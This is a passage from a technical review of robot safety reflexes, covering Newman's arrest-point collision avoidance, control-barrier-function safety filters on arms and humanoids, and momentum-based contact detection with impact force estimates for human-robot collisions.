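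| Voting in DAMN | Zero, as the lowest speed named | Another module has excluded obstacle avoidance from the vote |

All four architectures can stop the robot in time, but each can also be configured so that the planner's command reaches the motors unchanged. The choice of architecture therefore matters less for the person in the corridor than whether any software can disable the stop while the robot is running. DAMN's speed rule is the easiest to check, because one only has to confirm that the safety module takes part and that nothing changes the speed after the arbiter. Checking subsumption requires tracing every wire that could affect the halt signal, and doing so again whenever someone adds a layer.

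### Handing control back

Once the person in the corridor moves on, the robot should resume its delivery. The simplest approach is to let the planner's command through again as soon as the reflex no longer detects anyone. With this approach, if the reflex fires at 1 metre and the person is standing almost exactly that far away, a little noise in the readings can make the robot start and stop repeatedly. One remedy is to require more room for starting than for stopping, say 1.5 metres. Alfred's slow return to full speed also helped, because a single clear reading changed its speed only slightly.

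A robot can also repeat its movements away from an obstacle. Brooks's robot tended to overshoot and end up where Runaway made it move away again. If a planner keeps steering the robot back to its original path and the reflex keeps moving it away, the robot can go back and forth indefinitely.

A robot can also come to a standstill. When the sensors on Brooks's robot gave a false reading and the exploring layer chose a goal behind a wall, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out. Avoid did not respond to the small remaining force, so the robot did not move. After a few seconds, a module in the exploring layer detected that the robot was idle and started a search for another route. Alfred had similar trouble with obstacles directly in front, because its controller had no basis for choosing left or right. It turned one way and then the other, through larger and larger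 angles, until it found a way forward.

These methods detect that the robot has stopped, but not why. The robot would look for another way past a person who had collapsed in the corridor, just as it would with a wall. But the person may need help, or may be just outside the area the sensors cover.

The planner may also have no record that a reflex has acted. The walking-vehicle leg of 1988 avoided this by reporting each reaction to its planner. Without such a report, a planner designed to keep the robot on schedule could cause harm, for example if it adds 0.1 metres per second to its speed command for every second the robot falls behind. After a ten-second stop for the person in the corridor, the command would have risen from 1 to 2 metres per second. Unless something limited it, the robot would set off at that speed, and its braking distance would be four times as long as before.

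Hughes learned from a 1987 field test what a planner can lose by passing on too little information. Payton describes the test in *Exploiting Map Plans as Resources for Action*. The Autonomous Land Vehicle, a research vehicle of the US defence agency DARPA, had to cross open country without losing radio contact. A planner chose a route around one side of a rock outcrop because the rock might block the signal on the other side. It then reduced the route to an ordered list of points. The obstacle-avoidance software steered the vehicle, favouring the direction of the next point.

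The method had worked in simulation, but this time obstacles kept the vehicle from turning towards the second point after it reached the first, and it ended up on the wrong side of the outcrop. The radio still worked there, so the vehicle could have driven straight on to the third point, but it kept trying to reach the second. The engineers knew that the second point was only there to protect the radio link, but the list contained no reasons, so the software could not determine that the vehicle could skip it.

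In *Plan guided reaction*, Payton, Rosenblatt and Keirsey (1990) concluded that systems should lose as little information as possible, within and between their layers. They reported that this change greatly improved their own system. To find the best path, a route planner calculates a score for the best remaining route to the goal from every square of its map, then normally keeps one path and discards the rest. Payton proposed preserving this information by storing an arrow in each square that points to the best neighbouring square. If a reflex moves the vehicle off its path, the vehicle can follow the arrow in its new square without first reporting the detour to the planner.

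Payton treated these arrows as advice and let obstacle avoidance control the steering. This suits a safety reflex well, because the plan cannot prevent an interruption and remains useful after one. But the arrows are computed from the map, so if a bed is blocking the hospital corridor and the map doesn't include it, they will keep pointing through the bed.

The robot then has to report the obstruction to its planner. An office robot that used 3T had an event for a blocked hall, which prompted the planner to look for another way to the lift and check whether the robot could still meet its deadline. If the detour took too long, the robot gave up and returned to report the failure. In a hospital, someone would also have to decide how long the robot should wait before it reports a blocked hall. A robot that reports too soon will make a long detour whenever two nurses stop to talk, but one that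 waits too long will stand in the corridor while staff try to get the bed past it.

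## Reflexes that guarantee a stop before collision, from 1987

The delivery robot in the corridor could stop within 1 metre, but at twice the speed it would have needed 2 metres, so a reflex that fired at 1 metre would have come too late. A reflex that always fired at 2 metres would stop the robot 2 metres short of everything, even when it was moving slowly. Newman (1987), in *High-Speed Robot Control in Complex Environments*, avoided this by recalculating, hundreds of times a second, where a robot arm would come to rest if it braked as hard as it could. His reflex acts only when that stopping point reaches an obstacle. Under conditions he specified, this guarantees that the arm never hits anything.

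### The arrest point

Newman called the place where the arm would come to rest the arrest point. For a joint at angle θ that turns at speed v and can brake at a rate a, it lies at

θ_arrest = θ + v|v|/2a

Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the joint covers v²/2a before it stops. Writing v|v| instead of v² gives the right sign when the joint turns the other way.

Suppose a joint turns at 2 radians per second (a radian is about 57 degrees) and can brake at 10 radians per second squared. Its arrest point is 4/20 = 0.2 radians ahead, so a hand 1 metre from the joint would travel 20 cm before stopping. The reflex doesn't need to trigger yet if the nearest obstacle is beyond the arrest point, but if the obstacle is exactly there, the joint must brake fully at once.

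Newman advised assuming weaker brakes than the arm has. If the controller is set to use only 80 per cent of the available braking in its calculation, or 8 radians per second squared, it starts braking 0.25 radians from the obstacle. The extra 0.05 radians can absorb a sensor error or an obstacle that has moved closer. But the margin only helps if the real brakes are at least as strong as assumed. If they deliver only 7 radians per second squared, the joint needs 0.286 radians to stop and overshoots by 0.036, or nearly 4 cm at the hand.

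Earlier methods added up pushes from the obstacles, much as Brooks's lowest layer did. According to Newman, proofs that these methods were safe had to assume a robot capable of infinite acceleration. The total push could also change if a program described one long obstacle as two shorter ones side by side, even though the obstacle was the same. In Newman's version, an obstacle has no effect until the arrest point reaches it, and then the arm brakes fully. The arm can therefore work right next to an obstacle, as long as it approaches slowly enough.

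### Moving only into checked space

A computer checks for obstacles at intervals, and the joint keeps moving in between. Newman's system redrew its map of the obstacles at least 30 times a second. If the reflex also ran only 30 times a second, the joint in the example would move 0.067 radians between checks. Suppose the reflex brakes for obstacles within 0.2 radians, and an obstacle is 0.21 radians away at one check. The joint doesn't brake, and by the next check only 0.143 radians are left. Even with full braking, it then hits the obstacle at about 1.1 radians per second, more than half its original speed.

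The controller therefore has to inspect some space beyond the arrest point, and how much depends on how fast that point can move. It can move faster than the joint, because when the joint accelerates, its braking distance grows as its position advances. The arrest point stands still under full braking and moves at 2v under full acceleration, if the motor can speed the joint up as hard as it can brake it. In the example, it could advance by 0.133 radians between checks, or 0.144 including the speed the joint gains in that time, so inspecting from 0.2 to about 0.35 radians ahead is enough. Newman also inspected a strip on the near side of the arrest point, in case an obstacle had moved in.

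His reflex controller sends the motor controller a series of subgoals, each inside space it has already inspected and found clear, rather than sending the final goal and interrupting the movement when the inspection finds an obstacle. After each inspection, it moves the subgoal further on. As long as the subgoal stays ahead of the arrest point, the motor controller does not brake, and the arm accelerates just as it would towards the final goal. When the inspection finds an obstacle, the reflex controller keeps the subgoal short of it.

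This makes a software crash much less dangerous. If the reflex controller stops working, the motor controller still has the last subgoal, so the arm brakes and stops there. With the other design, the arm would continue to its final goal at full speed, whatever was in the way. Newman's safe subgoals don't help, though, if a part below the reflex controller fails, such as the motor controller or an amplifier.

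The subgoals also limit the arm's speed. Suppose the controller can clear only 0.1 radians of new space at each check, or 3 radians per second. The joint can't sustain a higher speed, because the motor controller brakes before the joint's arrest point passes the last subgoal. Full acceleration ends at about 1.5 radians per second, because the arrest point of an accelerating joint already moves at 3 radians per second by then. If the computer is too slow, the arm slows down but doesn't enter unchecked space.

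### Tests on real arms

Newman built a light, very fast arm with two joints that moved in a plane. Its controller used a map with one joint's angle on each axis, so each posture of the arm was a point. An obstacle appeared on the map as the set of postures in which some part of the arm would touch it. The map had 128 by 128 cells, each about 0.05 radians wide.

For an arm with two joints, the current posture and the arrest point form opposite corners of a rectangle on the map. The controller checked an L-shaped strip along its two leading edges. If it found an obstacle along one edge, only the joint moving in that direction had to brake, and the other could keep moving, so the arm could often slide past an obstacle without stopping.

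After 42 milliseconds of full acceleration by both joints, the rectangle measured 5 by 17 cells, and the controller needed 4.4 milliseconds to check 214 cells. Beyond this point the reflexes began to limit the arm's speed, holding the second joint to about 40 radians per second when it could otherwise have reached about 55 in a half turn. The inspection was slowest in empty space and faster in a cluttered workspace, because the controller could end a search early when it found an obstacle.

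Newman fitted obstacles with infrared beacons that flashed one at a time, so a light sensor could identify and locate each one. The sensor updated each position 500 times a second, about a hundred times faster than the best computer vision of the day. The beacons were a reasonable way to study control separately from vision, but they removed one of the hardest parts of protecting people, because the system couldn't detect anything that had no beacon and wasn't already on the map.

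Recordings of three movements show how the parts worked together. With a clear path, the arm went straight to its goal at full speed. When an obstacle blocked the path, the reflexes deflected the arm around it. In the third movement, the reflexes stopped the arm, which then needed a planner to go further. Newman reported that the reflexes kept the arm out of obstacles even at very high speeds. The three movements demonstrate the system well but are too few to show how often it would fail in a year of work.

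Newman (1989), in *Automatic obstacle avoidance at high speeds via reflex control*, adapted the reflexes to work under any controller that commands motor torques. He suggested using them to try out new controllers that might be unstable. Newman and Branicky (1990), in *Experiments in reflex control for industrial manipulators*, extended the method to an industrial robot, the General Electric GP132, and to obstacles in three dimensions. The planner now commanded accelerations instead of positions. The reflexes guaranteed that the robot would avoid stationary obstacles, and Newman and Branicky measured no significant distortion of the planner's commands when the reflexes were not needed.

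### What the guarantee assumes

The sensors have to detect every obstacle before the arrest point reaches it. If someone's arm is hidden behind a box, the controller may treat the arm's space as clear. The brakes also have to be at least as strong as the calculation assumes, even when the robot carries a load. Newman's robot arm carried no load, and he had balanced it so that moving one joint didn't disturb the other. On most robot arms, the available braking depends on the posture and the load, so the controller needs a good model or a generous margin.

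The third assumption, that obstacles stay still, is the hardest to meet near people. Newman allowed for slow-moving obstacles by drawing each obstacle one cell larger on the map and having the arm back away if one approached. His system could handle an edge moving across the map at up to 30 cells a second, which is about 18 cm per second for an object moving sideways past the arm's elbow. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second is nearly eight times as fast, so a robot near people needs extra distance to allow for their approach.

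Some slow movements were a problem too, because an object moving straight towards the elbow could make a new forbidden area suddenly appear on the map. Newman pointed out that no controller can guarantee that it will avoid all moving obstacles. If two obstacles close in on a joint from both sides, they will hit it however slowly they move and however agile the arm is. A guarantee that covers people therefore has to include some limit on what people do.

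### Safe but stuck

An arm that never enters a forbidden area may never reach its goal, just as Brooks's robot stopped when its goal was behind a wall. If the goal is behind a U-shaped obstacle, the arm can enter the U and stop at the bottom, even though it could reach the goal by going around.

Planners that could search for routes were far too slow. Newman cites one that took 7 hours to find a path for an arm with seven joints. He therefore added a simpler local planner between the reflexes and any full route planner. It used a method by V. Lumelsky called the "bug" algorithm, which guides a point through an unknown maze:

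1. Head for the goal until an obstacle blocks the way, and record where that happened.
2. Follow the obstacle's edge, always turning the same way.
3. On crossing the straight line from the recorded point to the goal, at a place closer to the goal, leave the edge and head for the goal again.

The condition in the third step prevents endless loops. Without it, a point could leave the edge too early, run into another part of the same obstacle and follow the edge back to where it started. In a flat maze whose walls don't move, the method always finds a path if one exists, though the path may be long.

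Newman's planner took over only when the arm had stalled, meaning both joints were blocked, or one was blocked and the other had already reached its target. It moved the arm step by step along the obstacle's edge until the map showed a clear straight line to the goal, then sent the arm straight towards it. All the planner's requests went through the reflexes, so a bad plan could waste time but couldn't send the arm into a stationary obstacle.

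The shortcut was also risky because the planner checked the straight line, but the arm took the fastest path, which could differ and lead back to where the arm had stalled. Newman found that his arm sometimes got stuck in this loop. He proposed simulating the fast path before letting the arm move, but hadn't built that yet.

The bug algorithm is also much weaker for arms with more joints. On a flat map, a planner can follow an edge in only two directions, but with three joints the edge becomes a surface with endless directions to choose from. Newman gives the example of a goal inside a hollow sphere with a single pinhole, where a planner that detects only the wall next to it might have to search the whole sphere to find the opening. Preventing a collision is easier because the controller has to check only the space the arm is about to enter.

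### From reflexes to safety filters

In *Reflexive collision avoidance*, Wikman, Branicky and Newman (1993) divided the reflex controller into two modules. One inspects the map of postures and approves box-shaped regions that contain no obstacles. The other passes on the planner's command if the approved regions allow it, and otherwise replaces it.

Engineers now call software of this kind a safety filter. It checks each command and changes it only when it would lead to an unsafe state. Many current filters use a control barrier function, for which recent papers cite 2014 work by Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada on adaptive cruise control. Such a function, h, gives every state of the robot a number that is positive if the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter allows only commands for which

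ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The value of h may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it gets closer to zero, and at zero it can't fall any further. A robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys the inequality therefore stays safe. If the requested command breaks the inequality, the filter looks for the closest command that satisfies it.

For this to work, the robot must always have at least one command that satisfies the inequality. Distance to the obstacle is a poor choice of h for a joint that takes time to brake. At 2 radians per second and 0.01 radians from an obstacle, the distance is still positive, but no command can prevent a collision. A better choice is the gap between the arrest point and the obstacle:

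h = d − v²/2a

Here d is the distance to the obstacle. If the joint accelerates towards the obstacle at a rate u, this gap changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/a), so the inequality becomes

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

The table applies this to the same joint, moving at 2 radians per second and braking at 10 radians per second squared, with α set to 10 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Gap h | What the filter allows |
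|---|---|---|
| 0.6 rad | 0.4 rad | Full acceleration |
| 0.5 rad | 0.3 rad | Half acceleration |
| 0.4 rad | 0.2 rad | Constant speed |
| 0.3 rad | 0.1 rad | At least half braking |
| 0.2 rad | 0 | Full braking |

In the last row the arrest point has reached the obstacle, and the filter does exactly what Newman's reflex would do. In the rows above, the filter already limits the joint, while Newman's reflex, in its ideal form, would not yet act. The filter gives a smoother stop but interferes earlier. A larger α delays the interference and makes the filter behave more like Newman's reflex.

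A late reaction needs frequent checks, just as it did in 1987, because the proof assumes that the inequality holds at every moment, while a computer can enforce it only at intervals. Suppose α is 60 and the filter runs 30 times a second. With a gap of 0.07 radians, the inequality still allows full acceleration. Before the next check, the arrest point can advance by 0.144 radians, which puts it beyond the obstacle, and even full braking is then too late.

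*Can I join you?* (2026) acknowledges this kind of gap between theory and practice. It describes a filter for humanoids moving in a group. The filter calculates an acceleration at fixed intervals, keeps it within the robots' limits and holds it until the next update. The paper calls the result a safety intervention and doesn't claim that it guarantees a collision-free path.

Many filters for real robots assume, for simplicity, that software can set speed directly. The distance d to the obstacle can then serve as h, and the inequality becomes v ≤ αd. With α at 5 per second, the joint in the example has to start slowing down 0.4 radians from the obstacle and never needs more than its 10 radians per second squared of braking. With α at 20, it can keep its full speed until it is 0.1 radians away, but it needs 0.2 radians to stop. It therefore hits the obstacle at about 1.4 radians per second,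 even though every command satisfied the inequality. Whoever sets α has to know how hard the robot can brake.

*Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) uses a simplified filter like this for a walking robot. The filter treats the robot as a disc whose velocity it can set directly, and uses a cautious α of 0.75, so h takes at least about 0.9 seconds to halve. A separate learned policy has to make the legs follow the commanded velocity.

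### A filter on a seven-jointed arm

An arm can hit something with its elbow while its hand is safe. To protect the whole arm, a filter has to apply the inequality at many points on the arm's surface at once. Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues did this at Caltech with a Franka FR3, a research arm with seven joints, in *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026).

They chose 30 points so that every part of the arm's surface was less than 10 cm from one of them, and then enlarged every obstacle by 10 cm. If all 30 points stay out of the enlarged obstacles, each point is at least 10 cm from every real obstacle, so no part of the arm can touch one. However, such a wide margin gets in the way in a tight space. With 121 points, the margin shrank to 5 cm, but the filter had more inequalities to satisfy. When the group tried margins of 20 cm or more, the filter sometimes found no command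 that satisfied all the inequalities.

The filter used a grid of 2 cm cubes that recorded which parts of the workspace were occupied. It solved Poisson's equation on this grid to calculate h, a smooth function that is zero on the surface of the enlarged obstacles and positive in the free space between them. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (Bahati, Bena and Ames, 2025) had introduced this method and demonstrated it on four-legged and humanoid robots. On the arm, calculating h took about 2 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, and finding the safe command took another 3. Both steps fit well within the 10 to 20 milliseconds between commands.

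In the first tests, the obstacles didn't move. An operator tried to steer the arm into boxes and spheres, and the filter kept all the points in safe space. In another run, the arm travelled back and forth between two places more than 25 times in under 4 minutes, which is decent evidence that the filter doesn't keep the arm safe just by hardly letting it move.

In the tests with a moving obstacle, the group attached a ball to a second robot arm and pushed it into the first arm's workspace by remote control or by hand. The first arm was supposed to hold its position, but the filter moved it out of the way. The arm avoided both the ball and the rest of the second arm when they approached from various directions and at higher speeds.

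These results are stronger than Newman's in several ways, since the arm had seven joints, worked in three dimensions and avoided an obstacle that people moved unpredictably. But Wilkinson and colleagues located the obstacle from the second robot's joint sensors, 100 times a second. Like Newman's beacons, these sensors gave the filter accurate positions without needing to recognise the obstacle in a camera image. A person has no such sensors, and the group names building the grid from 3D perception as future work.

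The guarantee also requires the arm to follow the commanded speeds accurately and the obstacle to move no faster than the arm and the filter can handle. Even then, the base can't move out of an obstacle's way, and the first few joints have few ways to do so.

### Seeing the obstacle

Other recent tests also rely on information that doesn't come from the robot's own sensors. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) compares several. One filter for a remotely operated Unitree G1 humanoid received obstacle positions from an Apple Vision Pro headset, and another for the same type of robot assumed that the shape of the surroundings was already known. The paper's own test used a depth camera mounted on the robot, which is closer to what a robot working among people would need.

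Poor sensing can cancel out the benefit of a better barrier. In *PAC-MAN*, Yang, Li and Ames (2026) used control barrier functions to guide the training of a G1 that dodged balls using only a camera on its head. The version that handled the joints together did best when it had the ball's exact position, but it got worse with a fixed camera. It recovered when the camera turned to follow the ball, or when a filter with exact positions ran alongside. For the real robot, they chose a simpler version, which succeeded on 95 per cent of throws. That is impressive for dodgeball, but one failure in 20 would be far too many for a safety reflex, and using a barrier in training does not guarantee what the robot does afterwards.

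Avoiding moving obstacles requires prediction as well as good sensors. *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025) adds prediction to the filter, so that the robot can react to where an obstacle is going. *Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) uses two filters in a row, the first of which is predictive. Newman similarly placed a local planner above the reflexes, but in *Layered Safety* both filters enforce a barrier.

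Zewe (2026), in *Planning system ensures a robot's flight path will remain collision-free*, reports that MIT researchers have developed a drone planner with a formal guarantee that covers unmapped places and unknown moving obstacles, the case Newman left open. But Newman's example of two obstacles closing in from both sides still holds, so any such guarantee must assume some limit on how the obstacles move. For a robot near people, the engineer has to decide how fast someone might step, reach or fall towards it, and the guarantee doesn't cover anyone who moves faster.

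## Detecting contact and what a reaction can still change, 2005 to 2017

A person grabbing a screwdriver from a workbench shared with a robot can move faster than the robot's safety filter allows for. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017) estimate in *Robot Collisions* that people are about ten times as fast as a typical geared robot arm, and they consider it basically impossible to guarantee in advance that the two won't collide. Some contact is also deliberate, as when a worker pushes the arm aside or guides it by hand.

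From 2005, researchers in Rome and at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) therefore worked on reflexes that start once the robot has touched someone. Such a reflex can't prevent the collision, so its value depends on how much of the harm is still to come when it acts.

### Detecting a push without skin

A robot arm without touch-sensitive skin can still detect a push from its effect on the arm's movement. *Sensorless robot collision detection and hybrid force/motion control* (De Luca and Mattone, 2005) treats a collision as if it were a fault in the motors. If a joint slows down while its motor is pulling normally, something outside must be pushing on the arm.

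Gravity has no effect on a joint that turns in a horizontal plane. If friction is ignored, only the motor and outside contact can change the joint's angular momentum, which is its moment of inertia times its speed. With a moment of inertia of 2 kg m² and a speed of 1 radian per second, the momentum is 2 units. If the motor applies no torque for the next 10 ms, the momentum should stay at 2. If the measured speed instead falls to 0.95, the momentum is 1.9, so an outside torque of 0.1/0.01 = 10 newton metres must have slowed the joint. If the contact is half a metre from the joint, that corresponds to a force of 20 newtons.

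An arm with several joints needs a fuller model, because gravity pulls on every link and each joint's movement affects the others. The method therefore depends on the equation of motion that Bekey and Tomović had hoped to do without. It calculates a signal r for each joint:

r = K[p − p₀ − ∫(τₘ − β + r)dt]

Here p is the momentum the joint has now, p₀ the momentum it started with and τₘ the motor torque. The term β covers gravity and the effects of speed. The integral predicts how much the momentum should have changed, and r is the discrepancy multiplied by a constant K. Including r in the integral keeps small errors from adding up indefinitely. If the model is exact, the equation simplifies to

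ṙ = K(τ_ext − r)

so r moves towards the outside torque τ_ext, quickly at first and then more slowly. It covers 63 per cent of the distance in a time of 1/K.

Calculating the outside torque from momentum uses the joint's speed rather than its acceleration. The torque can also be calculated directly from acceleration, but most robots measure only position, and differentiating position twice to get acceleration greatly magnifies the sensor noise.

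The signals also help locate the contact. A push on the fourth link can turn the first four joints but not the three beyond it, so the last joint with a clear signal indicates which link was hit. In a test for the 2017 survey, someone used a hand to block the fourth link of a lightweight arm. Only joints 2 and 4 had a signal from the contact. Joints 1 and 3 had none because the force exerted no torque on them.

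A simpler version monitors the arm's energy instead of its momentum, but a push changes the energy only if it speeds the arm up or slows it down. When Haddadin and colleagues pushed on a stationary arm, the energy signal didn't respond. It also missed a force at right angles to the arm's movement. This is a serious weakness near people, because an arm that has stopped with someone's hand underneath it may still be pressing down.

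De Luca and Mattone tested their momentum method on a simulated arm with two joints. After contact, the arm slid along the obstacle while controlling how hard it pressed, which is useful for following a surface but poorly suited to contact with a person. In *Collision detection and safe reaction with the DLR-III lightweight manipulator arm*, De Luca, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2006) aimed instead to limit injuries, and used the direction of the contact to choose a safe reaction. By 2017, commercial arms from KUKA and Franka Emika used the momentum method. *Sensorless Localization and Estimation of External Contact Force* (Castelmare and De Luca, 2025) still uses it as part of a newer method.

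### Setting the threshold

In practice r is never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy, friction changes with temperature, and the model may have the wrong weight for whatever the robot is carrying. In one of the survey's experiments, a 2.4 kg load missing from the controller's model produced an estimated force of about 23.5 newtons, as if someone were pressing down on the hand.

The reflex therefore needs a threshold. One way to set it is to run the robot through its movements with nobody touching it, record the largest value of r in each joint and add a margin. This prevents most false stops, but only when conditions are similar to those during the recording. A higher threshold tolerates more error but misses more light contacts.

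It also delays detection of harder ones. Suppose K is 50 per second, within the range of 25 to 75 that the survey found practical for its arm. The table shows how long r takes to reach two possible thresholds after a steady push begins.

| Outside torque on the joint | Threshold 4 Nm | Threshold 8 Nm |
|---|---|---|
| 40 Nm | 2 ms | 4 ms |
| 20 Nm | 4 ms | 10 ms |
| 8 Nm | 14 ms | Never |
| 5 Nm | 32 ms | Never |

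A larger K would shorten these times, but it would also let through more noise, which would require a higher threshold.

In the blocked-link test, the group set each threshold at 5 per cent of the joint's maximum torque, or 9 newton metres for the two joints nearest the base, and reported no false detections anywhere in the workspace. But the closer to the joint a force is applied, the larger it must be to reach the threshold. For a threshold of 9 newton metres, 9 newtons are enough at 1 metre from the joint, while at 10 cm it takes 90. Someone whose fingers are caught close to a joint may therefore be under much more force before the robot reacts.

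Model errors usually change slowly, while the signal from a collision changes quickly, so filtering out slow changes allows a lower detection threshold. In the DLR arm, filtering halved the threshold. The filter also removes the signal of a slow squeeze, so the group kept the unfiltered signal running alongside the filtered one.

The threshold can also separate accidental contact from deliberate contact. The DLR arm could slow down along its path when someone pushed gently against it, and move backward if the push grew stronger. Above a further threshold, it treated the contact as a collision. The distinction is crude because people can bump into a robot gently or shove it on purpose. But the arm gives way in either case, so a mistake shouldn't matter much.

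*Modular state-based behavior control for safe human-robot interaction* (Parusel, Haddadin and Albu-Schäffer, 2011) describes graded reflexes built into the arm's real-time software, where they overrode whatever task was running. At 50 per cent of maximum torque the arm went limp except for holding up its own weight, at 80 per cent it made a controlled stop, and at 95 per cent the brakes came on. Task programmers could choose the reactions to light contact but not these three. This design settles the old dispute about layers in favour of the reflex, at least for hard collisions. The order of the reactions is more questionable, because locked brakes can keep a person trapped.

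### Hitting a test sled, a dummy and a volunteer

In *Collision Detection and Reaction* (2008), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues measured how much difference a reflex makes after contact. They used DLR's Lightweight Robot III, a seven-jointed, 14 kg arm with a torque sensor in every joint. The sensors sit behind the gears, so friction in the motors hardly affects them. The arm could switch controllers within 1 ms.

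People don't respond to a blow the same way each time, so the group built a stand-in for a human arm from a soft-covered sled on a rail with a spring behind it. They adjusted its mass and spring until a blow at 0.4 metres per second produced roughly the same force over time as a blow to a real arm. Then they compared five ways for the robot to respond.

| Reaction | Result after the first force peak, at 0.4 m/s |
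|---|---|
| Carry on with the movement | The arm kept pressing against the sled's spring |
| Stop | The arm moved only 10 to 12 mm further, but the sled sprang back and hit it again |
| Float, with the motors carrying only the arm's weight | The arm stayed in contact longer, and the force reached zero within 400 ms |
| Float, with control that makes the arm feel lighter | Much the same as plain floating |
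| Retreat from the force | The arm withdrew fastest, but the sled hit it again and some force lingered |

The first peak was over in less than 25 ms, and none of the reactions reduced it. The group recommended retreating first and then floating, to combine a quick withdrawal with a gentle finish. The second blow in the stopping and retreating tests came partly from the sled, which had less damping than a human arm.

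In other tests, the robot hit a person who stood relaxed and couldn't see it coming. For blows to the chest at 0.7 metres per second, the arm detected the collision after about 14 ms. Both stopping and floating kept the force below about 75 newtons and brought it to zero within 100 ms. With no reaction, the force would have exceeded 150 newtons. When the robot hit an outstretched arm at 1.5 metres per second, the reflex had no effect on the short first impact but ended the push that followed.

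The tests went up to 2.7 metres per second without hurting anyone, but another series of tests makes it doubtful that the reflex was the reason. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes blows to a volunteer with the collision reaction switched off, at up to 2.7 metres per second to the chest, abdomen and shoulder, and up to 1.5 metres per second to the head. The volunteer wasn't injured either, so the light arm was probably safe enough without a reflex in these free impacts.

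### Why the first peak comes too soon

A collision usually has two parts, which Vorndamme and colleagues call impact phases I and II. These follow a phase before contact and precede one in which the robot returns to its task. In phase I, the robot and the body part hit each other, and the force rises and falls within milliseconds. In phase II, the robot keeps pushing. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) divides phase II into pushing, when the person can move away, and crushing, when something behind them prevents it.

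A simple model shows how little time there is in phase I. Treat the hand and the robot as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring stands for the give in the hand. How hard they hit depends on the reduced mass

μ = m_H m_R/(m_H + m_R)

where m_H is the effective mass of the hand and m_R that of the robot. At the moment of greatest compression, all the energy of their relative motion, ½μv², is in the spring, which holds ½kx². The force is kx, so its peak is

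F = v√(kμ)

and it arrives after a quarter of an oscillation:

t = (π/2)√(μ/k)

ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification that sets force limits for contact with robots, gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. The commercial guide *Cobot Safety* lists the same stiffness. The DLR arm had an effective mass of about 4 kg in its crash tests, so the reduced mass μ of the hand and arm is about 0.52 kg. At 0.5 metres per second, the force peaks at about 99 newtons after about 4 ms, and the hand and the robot separate after about 8 ms.

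The stiffness figure is uncertain. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, derived new stiffness values for Germany's accident insurers and warned that using the old values to test robots against new limits could endanger people's health. But the peak force depends on the square root of the stiffness, so if the real stiffness were half as large, the force would still reach 70 newtons, after about 6 ms.

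The DLR arm detects a collision too late for either case. In the 2017 survey's test, the arm hit a crash-test dummy's head at 2 metres per second. Contact lasted about 10 ms, and the collision signal came about 5 ms after contact began. Much of this delay comes from the arm's elastic joints, which have to bend before their sensors register a torque.

Even instant detection would hardly help. In the blocked-link test, the arm took about 200 ms to come to rest. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second that slowed evenly over the same time would lose only 2 per cent of its speed in the first 4 ms. The elastic joints also delay the motors' effect on the part that hits the hand. According to the survey, the joints of the outstretched DLR arm together act like a spring with a stiffness of about 7 newtons per millimetre at the point of contact. In the model, they transmit less than 1 newton between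 the motors and the hand by the time the force peaks.

The 2009 crash tests confirmed this. At the test centre of the German automobile club ADAC, the group drove the arm into a dummy at speeds of up to 2 metres per second. For head impacts, they triggered the reflex from an accelerometer on the part of the robot that struck the head. This made detection practically instant, but the injury measures were the same as with no reaction.

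This seems to conflict with the results from Wang and colleagues' humanoid, whose reflex did lower the first force peak. The reflex probably had time to act during that peak because the contact was softer and lasted longer. The chest tests fit this pattern, since a chest is softer than a head and the force on it took longer to build up.

### Speed, mass and padding

Since the reflex comes too late to soften a hard first impact, the designer has to limit the force in advance. Reducing speed is the most reliable way, because halving the speed halves the peak force, from 99 to about 49 newtons in the example. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) explains that ISO/TS 15066 uses the same relationship to find the highest permitted speed, dividing the permitted force by √(kμ).

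Making the robot lighter helps much less when the hand is free to move, because the hand is so light that it bounces away from almost any robot. If the hand is trapped against a surface, it can't bounce away, and μ becomes the robot's whole effective mass. The table gives the model's results for the DLR arm and three KUKA industrial robots, calculated with the effective masses from the 2009 tests and the same speed of 0.5 metres per second.

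| Robot | Total weight | Effective mass | Peak on a free hand | Peak on a trapped hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLR arm | 14 kg | 4 kg | 99 N | 274 N |
| KUKA KR3 | 54 kg | 12 kg | 104 N | 474 N |
| KUKA KR6 | 235 kg | 67 kg | 106 N | 1,121 N |
| KUKA KR500 | 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 106 N | 5,921 N |

The last figure would require the hand to compress by 8 cm, so in practice the robot would crush it. The effective masses apply only to the postures tested, and the same robot can have a much higher or lower effective mass in another posture.

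The effective mass of the person varies too. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* notes that ISO/TS 15066 treats a thigh, which weighs about 10 kg, as if it weighed 75 kg. The standard does this because a standing person can't easily move the leg away from a blow. The robot's mass therefore matters much more for a blow to the thigh than for one to a free hand.

Haddadin and colleagues found that a robot with an effective mass of about 17 kg hits the head with 90 per cent of the force of an infinitely heavy one. They compared a blow from a huge robot to running into a wall at the same speed. By the standard measures for car crashes, even their 2,350 kg robot was unlikely to severely injure a head that was free to move at 2 metres per second. But those measures predicted lesser injuries poorly. Under worst-case assumptions, a heavy robot could break facial bones at 0.5 to 1 metre per second.

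Padding reduces the peak force by spreading the impact over a longer time. If the robot in the hand example has a pad with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, the combined stiffness of pad and hand is about 8.8. The peak falls from 99 to 34 newtons and arrives after 12 ms instead of 4. The pad has to compress by 3.4 mm, so a 2 mm pad would compress fully and lose much of its effect.

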